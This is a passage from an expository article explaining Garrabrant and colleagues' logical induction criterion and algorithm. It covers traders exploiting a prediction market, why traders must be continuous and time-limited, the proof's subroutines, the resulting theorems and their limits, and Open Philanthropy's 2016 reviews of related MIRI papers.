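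Eells, and Ian Hacking before him in 1967, therefore called for a weaker requirement. Garrabrant and colleagues call this idea the cornerstone of their framework, although they find Hacking's methods unsatisfactory. Their version limits the bookmaker's computing time, an idea partly inspired by Scott Aaronson's 2013 argument that any account of logical uncertainty must involve computational complexity. They also compare their use of prices as probabilities to that of a 2012 paper by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock, who used prediction markets to design a learning algorithm that bets on events. Logical induction extends that idea to every sentence of a formal language.

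It isn't clear which of these sources Garrabrant had in mind in February. A reader of the retrospective asked how much the Dutch book theorems had contributed, because the market idea seemed to come from nowhere. The reply was only a prediction that they were between "very" and "crucially" important.

### Markets, traders and exploitation

The published criterion replaces the gambler with a trader and the announced probabilities with prices. Its definition has four parts.

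A deductive process is a computable procedure that releases a growing finite set of proved sentences, called D_n on day n. In the standard example, D_n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) with a proof of at most n characters.

A market is a computable sequence of price lists. On day n it gives each sentence φ a rational price P_n(φ) between 0 and 1. A share of φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 0.75. The reasoner must buy and sell at the listed prices, and traders may sell shares they don't own.

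Each day, a trader produces a trading strategy, which is a formula that turns the prices up to and including that day's into numbers of shares to buy or sell. For example, a trader might compare the prices of φ and "not not φ", which are true in exactly the same cases. Its strategy is to buy P_n(not not φ) − P_n(φ) shares of φ and sell the same number of shares of "not not φ". If the prices are 50 cents for "not not φ" and 40 cents for φ, the trader buys a tenth of a share of φ and sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ". The two holdings cancel out whether or not φ is true, and the trader keeps one cent. If φ is more expensive, the numbers are negative, so the trader sells φ and buys "not not φ".

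The formulas may use prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, maximums and a form of division that never divides by less than 1. These operations are all continuous, so a small change in prices makes only a small change in the order. The criterion covers only traders that can write down their formula for day n in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

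The last part is exploitation. Many of a trader's shares will be in sentences that nobody has proved or disproved, so Garrabrant and colleagues value them in every world that is still plausible. A world here is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything in D_n true and obeys the rules for "not", "and", "or" and the other logical connectives. It might still contain bad arithmetic that the deductive process has yet to rule out. If W(φ) is 1 when φ is true in world W and 0 when it is false, the trader's net worth in W on day n is

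Σ (shares of φ bought on day i) · (W(φ) − P_i(φ)),

where the sum runs over all sentences φ and all days i up to n, and sales count as negative purchases. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all the worlds plausible on those days, is bounded below but not bounded above.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share a day, and the deductive process releases the sentence on day 100. On day 99 the trader could be down $49.50 in some plausible world. From day 100 the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the trader is up $50 and gains another 50 cents every day. Its possible losses never exceed $49.50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

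A trader can also exploit the market using sentences that the process never settles. Suppose "φ or ψ" is provable, but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the process releases "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat the purchase forever. EvOp and the 2015 Benford algorithm both got stuck when they had to wait for the answer to an undecidable sentence. Here a trader can profit without that answer, because the worlds in which it would lose money are no longer plausible.

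The lower bound excludes traders who win only by taking ever larger risks. Suppose a trader buys 10 shares at a low price and sells them at a high one, then does the same with 100 shares, then with 1,000. It profits every round, but while it holds each batch it could lose far more than it has gained so far. Its possible losses have no bound, so it doesn't count as exploiting the market.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no polynomial-time trader exploits the market. Such a market is called a logical inductor.

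Unlike the classical requirement, the criterion lets the reasoner lose money repeatedly to a trader who knows more, as long as the trader's total winnings stay finite. The criterion is stricter in another respect, because a trader can exploit the reasoner without a guaranteed win if its losses are bounded and its possible winnings in plausible worlds are not.

Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time partly for convenience. They note that a stricter limit, such as a number of steps proportional to n², would give "dumber" inductors that run faster.

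### Why traders must be continuous

The market has to set its prices while taking into account how traders will respond to them. This is circular, and some sentences make it worse, such as a sentence χ that is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and buyers profit. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false and sellers profit. A trader that buys χ below 50 cents and sells it otherwise therefore profits at every possible price.

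A continuous trader can't switch so abruptly. Suppose it tries to imitate this strategy by buying 100 · (0.5 − p) shares at price p. It buys one share at 49 cents and sells one at 51 cents, but at exactly 50 cents it does nothing. More generally, if a continuous trader buys at one price and sells at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither, and the market price can be set there. In effect, a continuous trader sees prices with only finite precision, because a small enough change in price barely changes its trades.

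Taylor's suggestion drew on a similar way of handling self-reference. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) studies an oracle that answers questions such as "does machine M return 1 with probability greater than p?", where M can consult the same oracle. Suppose M consults the oracle about its own output, with p set to 1/2, and returns 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". Then neither answer can be right if the oracle always gives it. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly p. If it answers "yes" half the time, M returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so there is no contradiction.

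Logical inductors handle sentences like χ similarly. For a sequence of sentences of the form "I have probability less than 50% on the nth day", MIRI reports that the prices get extremely close to 50 cents. They land slightly above or below it in a pattern that no polynomial-time method can predict.

Traders also need a time limit, because a trader with unlimited time could run the market's own program to find out the day's price of a sentence like χ. If the price will be below 50 cents, it could place a fixed order to buy one share, and otherwise a fixed order to sell one. A fixed order doesn't vary with the prices, so it counts as continuous. If the trader waited for the deductive process to settle each bet before making the next, it would gain at least 50 cents each time and never have more than 50 cents at risk. If the criterion allowed traders like this, no computable market could satisfy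 it.

Statisticians had used the same continuity argument a decade earlier. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) describes a game in which a Skeptic bets against a Forecaster's probability for a yes-or-no event. The Skeptic first announces a continuous function S(p), the size of the bet at each probability p. The Forecaster then chooses p, and the Skeptic gains S(p) · (y − p), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Forecaster can always prevent a gain. If S(p) = 0 for some p, the Forecaster chooses that p. Otherwise, because S is continuous, it is either always positive, and the Forecaster chooses p = 1, or always negative, and the Forecaster chooses p = 0. Vovk and colleagues also discuss a sequence in which each event happens exactly when its forecast is below 0.5. Their forecasts approach 0.5, and no observer who sees them with only finite precision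 can detect a bias.

The related work section of the logical induction paper doesn't mention defensive forecasting, and a forum commenter later suggested that defensive forecasting deserved credit as a precursor. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) also notes the similarity between the two, and applies ideas from logical induction to predicting sequences, with a "forecaster" in place of the market and "gamblers" in place of traders. Research on defensive forecasting continues, and *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys its algorithms.

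The 2005 game, though, involves one event at a time, and its outcome is known before the next round. A logical inductor has to assign probabilities to many related sentences at once, and their truth values may become known very late or never.

### Setting prices against one trader

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process there is a computable logical inductor. Their algorithm, LIA, first solves the problem for a single trader and then combines all the polynomial-time traders into one.

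Take a market with one sentence and two traders. At price p, the first trader buys 2(0.3 − p) shares and the second buys 0.6 − p. Their total demand is

2(0.3 − p) + (0.6 − p) = 1.2 − 3p,

which is zero at p = 0.4. At that price the first trader sells 0.2 shares and the second buys 0.2. If the sentence is true, the second trader gains 12 cents and the first loses 12 cents. If it is false, the first gains 8 cents and the second loses 8 cents. The two traders together gain nothing either way. The first trader thinks the right price is 0.3 and the second thinks it is 0.6, and the market price is closer to 0.3 because the first trader responds twice as strongly to a difference in price.

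With many sentences, the demand for one can depend on the prices of all the others, so the algorithm can't balance them one at a time. The paper instead uses a rule for adjusting all the prices together:

new price of φ = old price of φ + number of shares of φ demanded,

with any result below 0 raised to 0 and any result above 1 lowered to 1. This rule is continuous because the trading strategy is continuous. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem says that any continuous map from a cube of any finite dimension to itself leaves at least one point where it is, so some set of prices doesn't change under the rule. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences that cost $1 and sells only sentences that cost nothing. It can't profit from either kind of trade in any world.

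The theorem guarantees that such prices exist, but applying the rule repeatedly may not find them. In the example with two traders, a starting price of 0.5 leads to 0.2, 0.8, 0 and 1, and then the price alternates between 0 and 1 forever. The paper's subroutine, MarketMaker, therefore searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. Each strategy involves only finitely many sentences, so there are finitely many combinations of truth values to check. Over all days the trader gains less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is $1.

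MarketMaker makes no use of proofs and knows nothing about logic. It would work just as well if the sentences were meaningless labels.

### Combining all the traders

Simply adding all the traders together would not work, because one trader's unlimited losses could cancel out another's unlimited gains. A second subroutine, Budgeter, prevents this by giving a trader a budget of b dollars and reducing any trade that could take its losses past b in a plausible world. Suppose a trader has a budget of $5 and is already down $3 in some plausible world. If it proposes a trade that would lose another $4 in that world, Budgeter cuts the trade in half, so that it loses only the remaining $2. If the trader's original strategy has already lost b dollars in some world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter stops it from trading altogether.

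A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, so with a large enough budget it can trade as before. Budgeter is the only part of the algorithm that uses the deductive process. A new proof can free up part of a trader's budget for other bets by ruling out the worlds in which the trader would have lost money.

The third subroutine, TradingFirm, combines the traders. It lists every pair of a program and a polynomial, so the list includes every polynomial-time trader. It runs each program for only as many steps as its polynomial allows, and a program that hasn't produced a valid strategy by then makes no trades that day. The kth trader joins on day k. TradingFirm includes a copy of it with each budget b = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and multiplies that copy's trades by 2^(−k−b). There are infinitely many budgets, but on any given day all the large enough ones leave the trader's orders unchanged,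 so TradingFirm can add those copies together in a single term.

The weights limit the firm's losses. Even if every copy lost its whole budget, the firm would lose

Σ b · 2^(−k−b) = $2,

where the sum is over all k and b. If any one copy makes unlimited gains, the firm receives a fixed fraction of them and loses at most $2 on the rest, so its gains are unlimited too. This means that if any polynomial-time trader exploits the market, the firm does as well.

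Each day, LIA computes the firm's strategy from the previous days' prices, then uses MarketMaker to set the new prices against it. This keeps the firm's total gain below $1 in every world, so neither the firm nor any polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

The same numbers limit how much each trader can win. After it joins, the kth trader with budget b can never be ahead by 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars or more, because the firm would then be ahead by at least $1. For the tenth trader with a budget of $5, the limit is $98,304. A trader later in the list has a smaller weight in the firm, so the market may lose money to it for much longer before the prices correct the mistake.

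## Does the criterion deliver what the earlier tests asked for?

Each of the earlier tests rules out a kind of bad probability that a trader could profit from. Garrabrant and colleagues prove their central theorems by assuming that the market keeps making a certain mistake and then constructing a polynomial-time trader that would exploit it. Finding a profitable bet is usually easy, but keeping the trader's possible losses bounded is harder, because the deductive process may take an enormous amount of time to settle the claims it has bet on.

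### Prices that never settle

Limit coherence requires the price of every sentence to converge. If the price of φ instead swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could gain 20 cents per cycle by buying a share at 40 cents and selling it at 60. The profit wouldn't depend on whether φ is true, or on whether the axioms ever settle it, because the trader holds no shares at the end of each cycle.

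The trader in the proof differs from this one in two ways. Its orders change gradually with the price, as the criterion requires. It might buy nothing at 46 cents or above, half a share at 44 cents, and a whole share at 42 cents or below, and then sell in the same way as the price rises from 54 to 58 cents. It also never holds more than one share, so it never has more than 46 cents at risk.

Once prices converge, similar traders make the limits coherent, for example by buying a proved theorem every day if its price settles below $1.

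### Learning the Benford frequency

Suppose that on every day n the market prices the sentence "the first digit of 3 ↑^n 3 is a 1" at 0.50. If about 30.1% of these sentences are true, a seller receives 50 cents per share and pays out about 30 cents on average, gaining about 20 cents. After a thousand settled bets, the seller would be ahead by about $199.

But the deductive process takes far longer than a day to settle most of these sentences. A trader who sells one share a day might have a hundred unsettled bets after a hundred days. In some plausible world all hundred sentences are true and the trader is down $50, and this possible loss keeps growing. The trader in the paper therefore never has more than one share's worth of unsettled bets. Each day it spends a limited number of steps checking whether the deductive process has settled its earlier bets, and it bets again only when it finds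 that one has been settled. The waits between bets become extremely long, but the criterion sets no time limit on exploitation. The trader may lose a finite amount early on, but after that its gains grow without limit.

A single undecidable sentence would tie up this trader's money for good, so the theorem covers only sequences of decidable sentences. This is a smaller problem than it was for the 2015 algorithm, because it stops only one trader.

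The general theorem replaces irreducible patterns with pseudorandom sequences. A sequence of decidable sentences is pseudorandom with frequency p if the fraction of true sentences tends to p in every infinite selection that an efficient strategy can make. The selection may depend continuously on the market's prices and may give some sentences more weight than others. If a program can also list the sentences in polynomial time, the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to p. The definition has to cover selections that depend on prices because the trader in the proof bets according to prices, and the frequency must be p among the sentences the trader bets on.

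The definition of a pseudorandom sequence differs slightly from that of an irreducible pattern, which set an exact limit on how far frequencies could stray, but only for programs that ran within the time allowance T(N). The frequencies in a pseudorandom sequence only have to converge, but the sequence has to look random to more powerful reasoners, with about as much time as the inductor, because market prices can reflect anything the inductor has had time to compute. It is still an assumption, as it was in 2015, that the first digits of 3 ↑^n 3 look this random.

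Under the changed definition, the theorems settle the two questions that the 2015 paper left open. They prove that a single algorithm can learn the right frequencies and also assign every sentence probabilities that converge, with coherent limits even for undecidable sentences.

### Bets on repeated coins

EvOp's coin example, in which forecasters predict each fair coin ten times as often as the one before, is a useful check on the definition of exploitation. Suppose that a trader copies the forecaster who always says heads by buying a share of heads at 50 cents each time:

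| Coin | Shares bought | Worst plausible net worth before the result | Result | Net worth after the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −$0.50 | tails | −$0.50 |
| 2 | 10 | −$5.50 | tails | −$5.50 |
| 3 | 100 | −$55.50 | tails | −$55.50 |
| 4 | 1,000 | −$555.50 | heads | $444.50 |
| 5 | 10,000 | −$4,555.50 | tails | −$4,555.50 |

The trader's winnings and its plausible losses are both unbounded, so it doesn't exploit the market, which can keep charging 50 cents. If the trader bought only one share per coin, its net worth would be a fair random walk, which eventually falls below any fixed level.

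This shows that the always-heads trader does not force the price away from 0.50, but it doesn't explain what keeps the price there. The paper considers sentences in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the parity of a single late digit of π decides the truth of every sentence in a cluster. The fraction of true sentences never converges, so the basic theorem on pseudorandom sequences doesn't apply. A stronger version of the theorem considers only "patient" selections, which put a bounded total weight on the sentences between day n and some later day f(n). With f(n) = 10n, no cluster can count for more than a fixed amount, much as EvOp counted each coin at most once. If the digits are unpredictable, the frequency on every patient selection is 1/2 and the prices tend to 0.50. The same reasoning gives log10(2) on the Entangled Benford Test if those first digits are also unpredictable.

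### Calibration

Clusters also make it hard to say what good calibration means. If the first three clusters are false and the fourth is true, then 1,000 of the 1,111 sentences, or 90%, are true, although the reasoner gave each one probability 0.50. If the fifth cluster is false, the figure drops to 9%. The reasoner looks badly calibrated almost every day, even though it gave the right probabilities throughout.

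By the paper's calibration theorem, among sentences that a logical inductor prices near 0.80, the fraction that are true converges to about 0.80 if it converges at all. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that calibration is a weak property, because a reasoner can cheat by assigning 0.80 to sentences it is sure are true, to make up for others it priced too high.

The theorem on unbiasedness from feedback gives a guarantee that is harder to satisfy by cheating. It covers selections of sentences spaced far enough apart that a polynomial-time machine can work out each answer before the next question arrives. On any such selection, the difference between the average price and the fraction of true sentences tends to zero. If prices averaged 0.55 on sentences of which half were true, a seller could gain an average of 5 cents a share with never more than one bet open. Garrabrant's 2015 sleeping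 experts algorithm worked in roughly this setting, since it also depended on answers arriving in time.

### Logical relations before the proof arrives

Suppose that exactly one of three claims is true and that the market prices them at $0.45, $0.35 and $0.30, or $1.10 in total. A trader who sells one share of each receives $1.10 and must pay out $1, gaining 10 cents without knowing which claim is true.

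Until the deductive process has established that the claims exclude each other, however, all three are true in some plausible world. The trader would owe $3 in that world and lose $1.90. So it sells one set and waits until every plausible world makes exactly one claim true before selling another. If the prices add up to 0.90 instead, it buys one share of each and risks 90 cents. The theorem on exclusive and exhaustive relations follows. For any fixed number of such claims, the nth set of prices adds up to nearly 1 by day n, once n is large enough.

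When there are three claims, this is the third condition of inductive coherence. The first condition, that the price of a contradiction tends to 0, follows from limit coherence. The second requires the price of φ_n on day n to converge whenever each sentence in the sequence φ_1, φ_2, … provably implies the next.

To derive it, write P_∞(φ) for the limit of φ's price. Limit coherence gives P_∞(φ_1) ≤ P_∞(φ_2) ≤ …, and none of these numbers exceeds 1, so they converge to some number L. The paper's preemptive learning theorem connects these limits to the prices on day n:

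- lim inf P_n(φ_n) = lim inf (the upper bound on φ_n's price from day n onwards)
- lim sup P_n(φ_n) = lim sup (the lower bound on φ_n's price from day n onwards)

The lim inf and lim sup are the lowest and highest values that a sequence keeps returning to, at least approximately. The upper bound on φ_n's price is always at least P_∞(φ_n), so the first line is at least L. The lower bound is always at most P_∞(φ_n), so the second line is at most L. The lowest recurring value of P_n(φ_n) is therefore at least L and the highest is at most L, so P_n(φ_n) converges to L.

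Logical inductors do much more than satisfy the three conditions. If exactly three of every seven claims in some list are true, the seven prices will eventually add up to about 3, even if nobody can tell which three are true. The same holds for any other linear relation that a program can write down quickly. Like any inductively coherent reasoner, a logical inductor also comes to believe quickly computable lists of theorems before they are proved. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might start trusting Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after checking enough of the earlier ones.

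The modified Demski prior could satisfy inductive coherence while giving probability 0.91 to the claim that a late digit of π is a 7. A logical inductor can't keep doing this. If the positions of the digits grow too fast for it to compute the digits before pricing them, and no efficient strategy can find a pattern in them, its price for each of the ten possible values tends to 0.10.

### Guarantees without a timetable

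The 2015 Benford algorithm has an explicit limit on its running time, but the logical induction algorithm does not. Its running time depends on the order in which it lists traders and the order in which it searches through candidate prices, and "Logical Induction" specifies neither order.

The criterion also guarantees nothing about any particular day. If every price a logical inductor sets on day 23 is changed to zero, the result is still a logical inductor, because no trader can gain an unlimited amount from finitely many bad days. Limit coherence had partly the same weakness. The criterion improves on it because a logical inductor faces a new question every day and has to get the nth one roughly right by day n for all sufficiently large n, although the theorems don't specify how large.

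The criterion guarantees that the price of every theorem converges to 1, but no algorithm that satisfies it can have a computable bound on how long this takes. Suppose a program could take any sentence φ and any margin, and name a day after which the price of φ must stay within that margin of 1 if φ is a theorem. We could then find out whether any φ is provable by running two searches at once. The first looks for a proof of φ. The second tries smaller and smaller margins, and looks for a day after the named one on which the price is outside the margin. If φ is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, the second does, because the price of an unprovable sentence converges to something below 1. But no program can decide provability in arithmetic, so a program that names these days can't exist.

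The proof of the fact about unprovable sentences uses its own trader. The argument is easiest to follow in the mirror case, where the axioms cannot refute φ but its price falls towards 0. The trader buys one share when the price is below 50 cents, another when it is below 25 cents, another when it is below 12.5 cents, and so on, spending less than $1 in total. There is always a plausible world in which φ is true, and in that world the value of the trader's shares grows without limit.

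EvOp's guarantee of matching an optimal forecaster in a random environment also does not carry over, at least in its original form. The logical induction paper has no theorem about random environments or general loss functions. The nearest result is a version of its theorem on pseudorandom sequences in which the target probability can vary from sentence to sentence. If an efficient rule assigns probability p_n to the nth sentence, and no patient selection reveals a bias in these numbers, the market's prices approach p_n. Unlike EvOp's theorem, this result covers fixed sequences such as the digits of π.

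### Twelve out of seventeen

The logical induction paper lists seventeen properties that researchers and philosophers have wanted from a logically uncertain reasoner. Garrabrant and colleagues designed their algorithm to have two of them, computability and immunity to Dutch books in practice. They prove that ten more, numbers 2 to 11 on the list, follow from the criterion, including coherence in the limit, learning of statistical patterns, calibration, and trust in one's own future beliefs. They take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of good reasoning, though they accept that people may disagree about properties that hold only in the long run.

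Logical inductors cannot achieve property 13, Gaifman inductivity, which requires a reasoner to approach certainty about a true general claim as it sees more and more instances. An example is the statement that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic. If the axioms are consistent, they prove this for each number separately, but by Gödel's theorem they do not prove the general statement. The probability that a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic assigns to the statement therefore cannot converge to 1. No other computable method with coherent limits can achieve Gaifman inductivity either. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that even a much weaker form of coherence conflicts with it if the reasoner also avoids unfounded certainty.

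Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, examine several natural ways to assign probabilities to sentences in a language that includes arithmetic. Many of them produce probabilities that no formula of arithmetic can define. The most natural weaker version makes the probabilities definable but not computable. The limiting prices of a logical inductor are also definable but not computable, although a program can compute the prices for any given day.

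The algorithm also lacks properties 14 and 15, efficiency and decision rationality. It cannot choose what to think about, so someone who wanted to know about Goldbach's conjecture could not tell it to concentrate on that question. It is less clear whether the algorithm has the last two properties, which are giving sensible answers about impossible situations and letting old evidence count in favour of a newly invented theory. As an example of an impossible situation, a mathematician in 1993 could say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. A logical inductor that had not yet seen a proof might well have reasonable beliefs about this too, but no theorem guarantees it.

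The shorter conference version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), lists only the twelve properties that logical inductors have, but it adds the concession that the way a logical inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent". Someone might still find a more principled account of how a single new proof should change the probabilities of related claims.

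### What reviewers made of the two halves

In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy was considering whether to fund MIRI and asked outside experts and its own advisers to assess some of MIRI's recent work. The reviewers were mostly unimpressed. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers the papers on inductive coherence and EvOp, but not logical induction itself.

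One external reviewer thought that a competent graduate student could derive the main EvOp results in a day or two. Another estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks. The second reviewer also found gaps in a lemma that the main theorem depends on, but suspected that the proof could be repaired. This reviewer corrected the paper's account of earlier work too, noting that a 2013 result by Pooria Joulani and colleagues already allowed unbounded delays, as long as they grow more slowly than the time elapsed.

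Soares (2016) replied for MIRI in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. He agreed that the proof was "a bit lax" and said that Jessica Taylor had written clarifications confirming the disputed steps. The second reviewer had also asked why the researchers didn't use a standard method that weights forecasters by their past success. Soares answered that this method fails on the repeated coins, because by the end of each long run its weight has moved almost entirely to whichever side the last coin favoured.

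Soares largely agreed with the critics about the significance of the two papers. He found neither especially compelling on its own. MIRI was interested in the difficulty of combining them, which had led to logical induction.

Some of the objections to inductive coherence also apply to logical induction. A reviewer strongly suspected that no algorithm could tell how close a sentence's current probability is to its final value, which would make the probabilities hard to use. The proof that there is no timetable for convergence confirms much of this suspicion for logical inductors. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers objected that a reasoner with limited time could be inductively coherent and still express certainty about things it hadn't proved. A logical inductor could do the same on any finite number of days.

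Logical induction does better on two other complaints. The first reviewer asked what use the limiting probability of an undecidable sentence would be. Garrabrant and colleagues give a partial answer by adding symbols b_1, b_2, …, not constrained by the axioms, to represent a sequence of observations. A logical inductor's limiting probability for any finite sequence is at least a fixed fraction of the probability given by Solomonoff's ideal predictor, so its beliefs about undecidable sentences can support ordinary prediction from data. The same reviewer saw no obvious way to build prior beliefs into an inductively coherent algorithm. A logical inductor can take on new assumptions by conditioning, because its probabilities given an extra axiom form a logical inductor for the enlarged set of axioms.

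Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $500,000 in 2016, despite its "strong reservations" about the research. That autumn MIRI pointed prospective donors to discussions of logical induction on two mathematics blogs, Shtetl-Optimized and The n-Category Café.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as one answer to a problem with programs such as FairBot, which base their decisions on whether they can prove a required statement within a fixed limit. Such a program treats a statement that is almost certainly true but too hard to prove within that limit the same as one that is almost certainly false. A logical inductor can assign the two very different probabilities.
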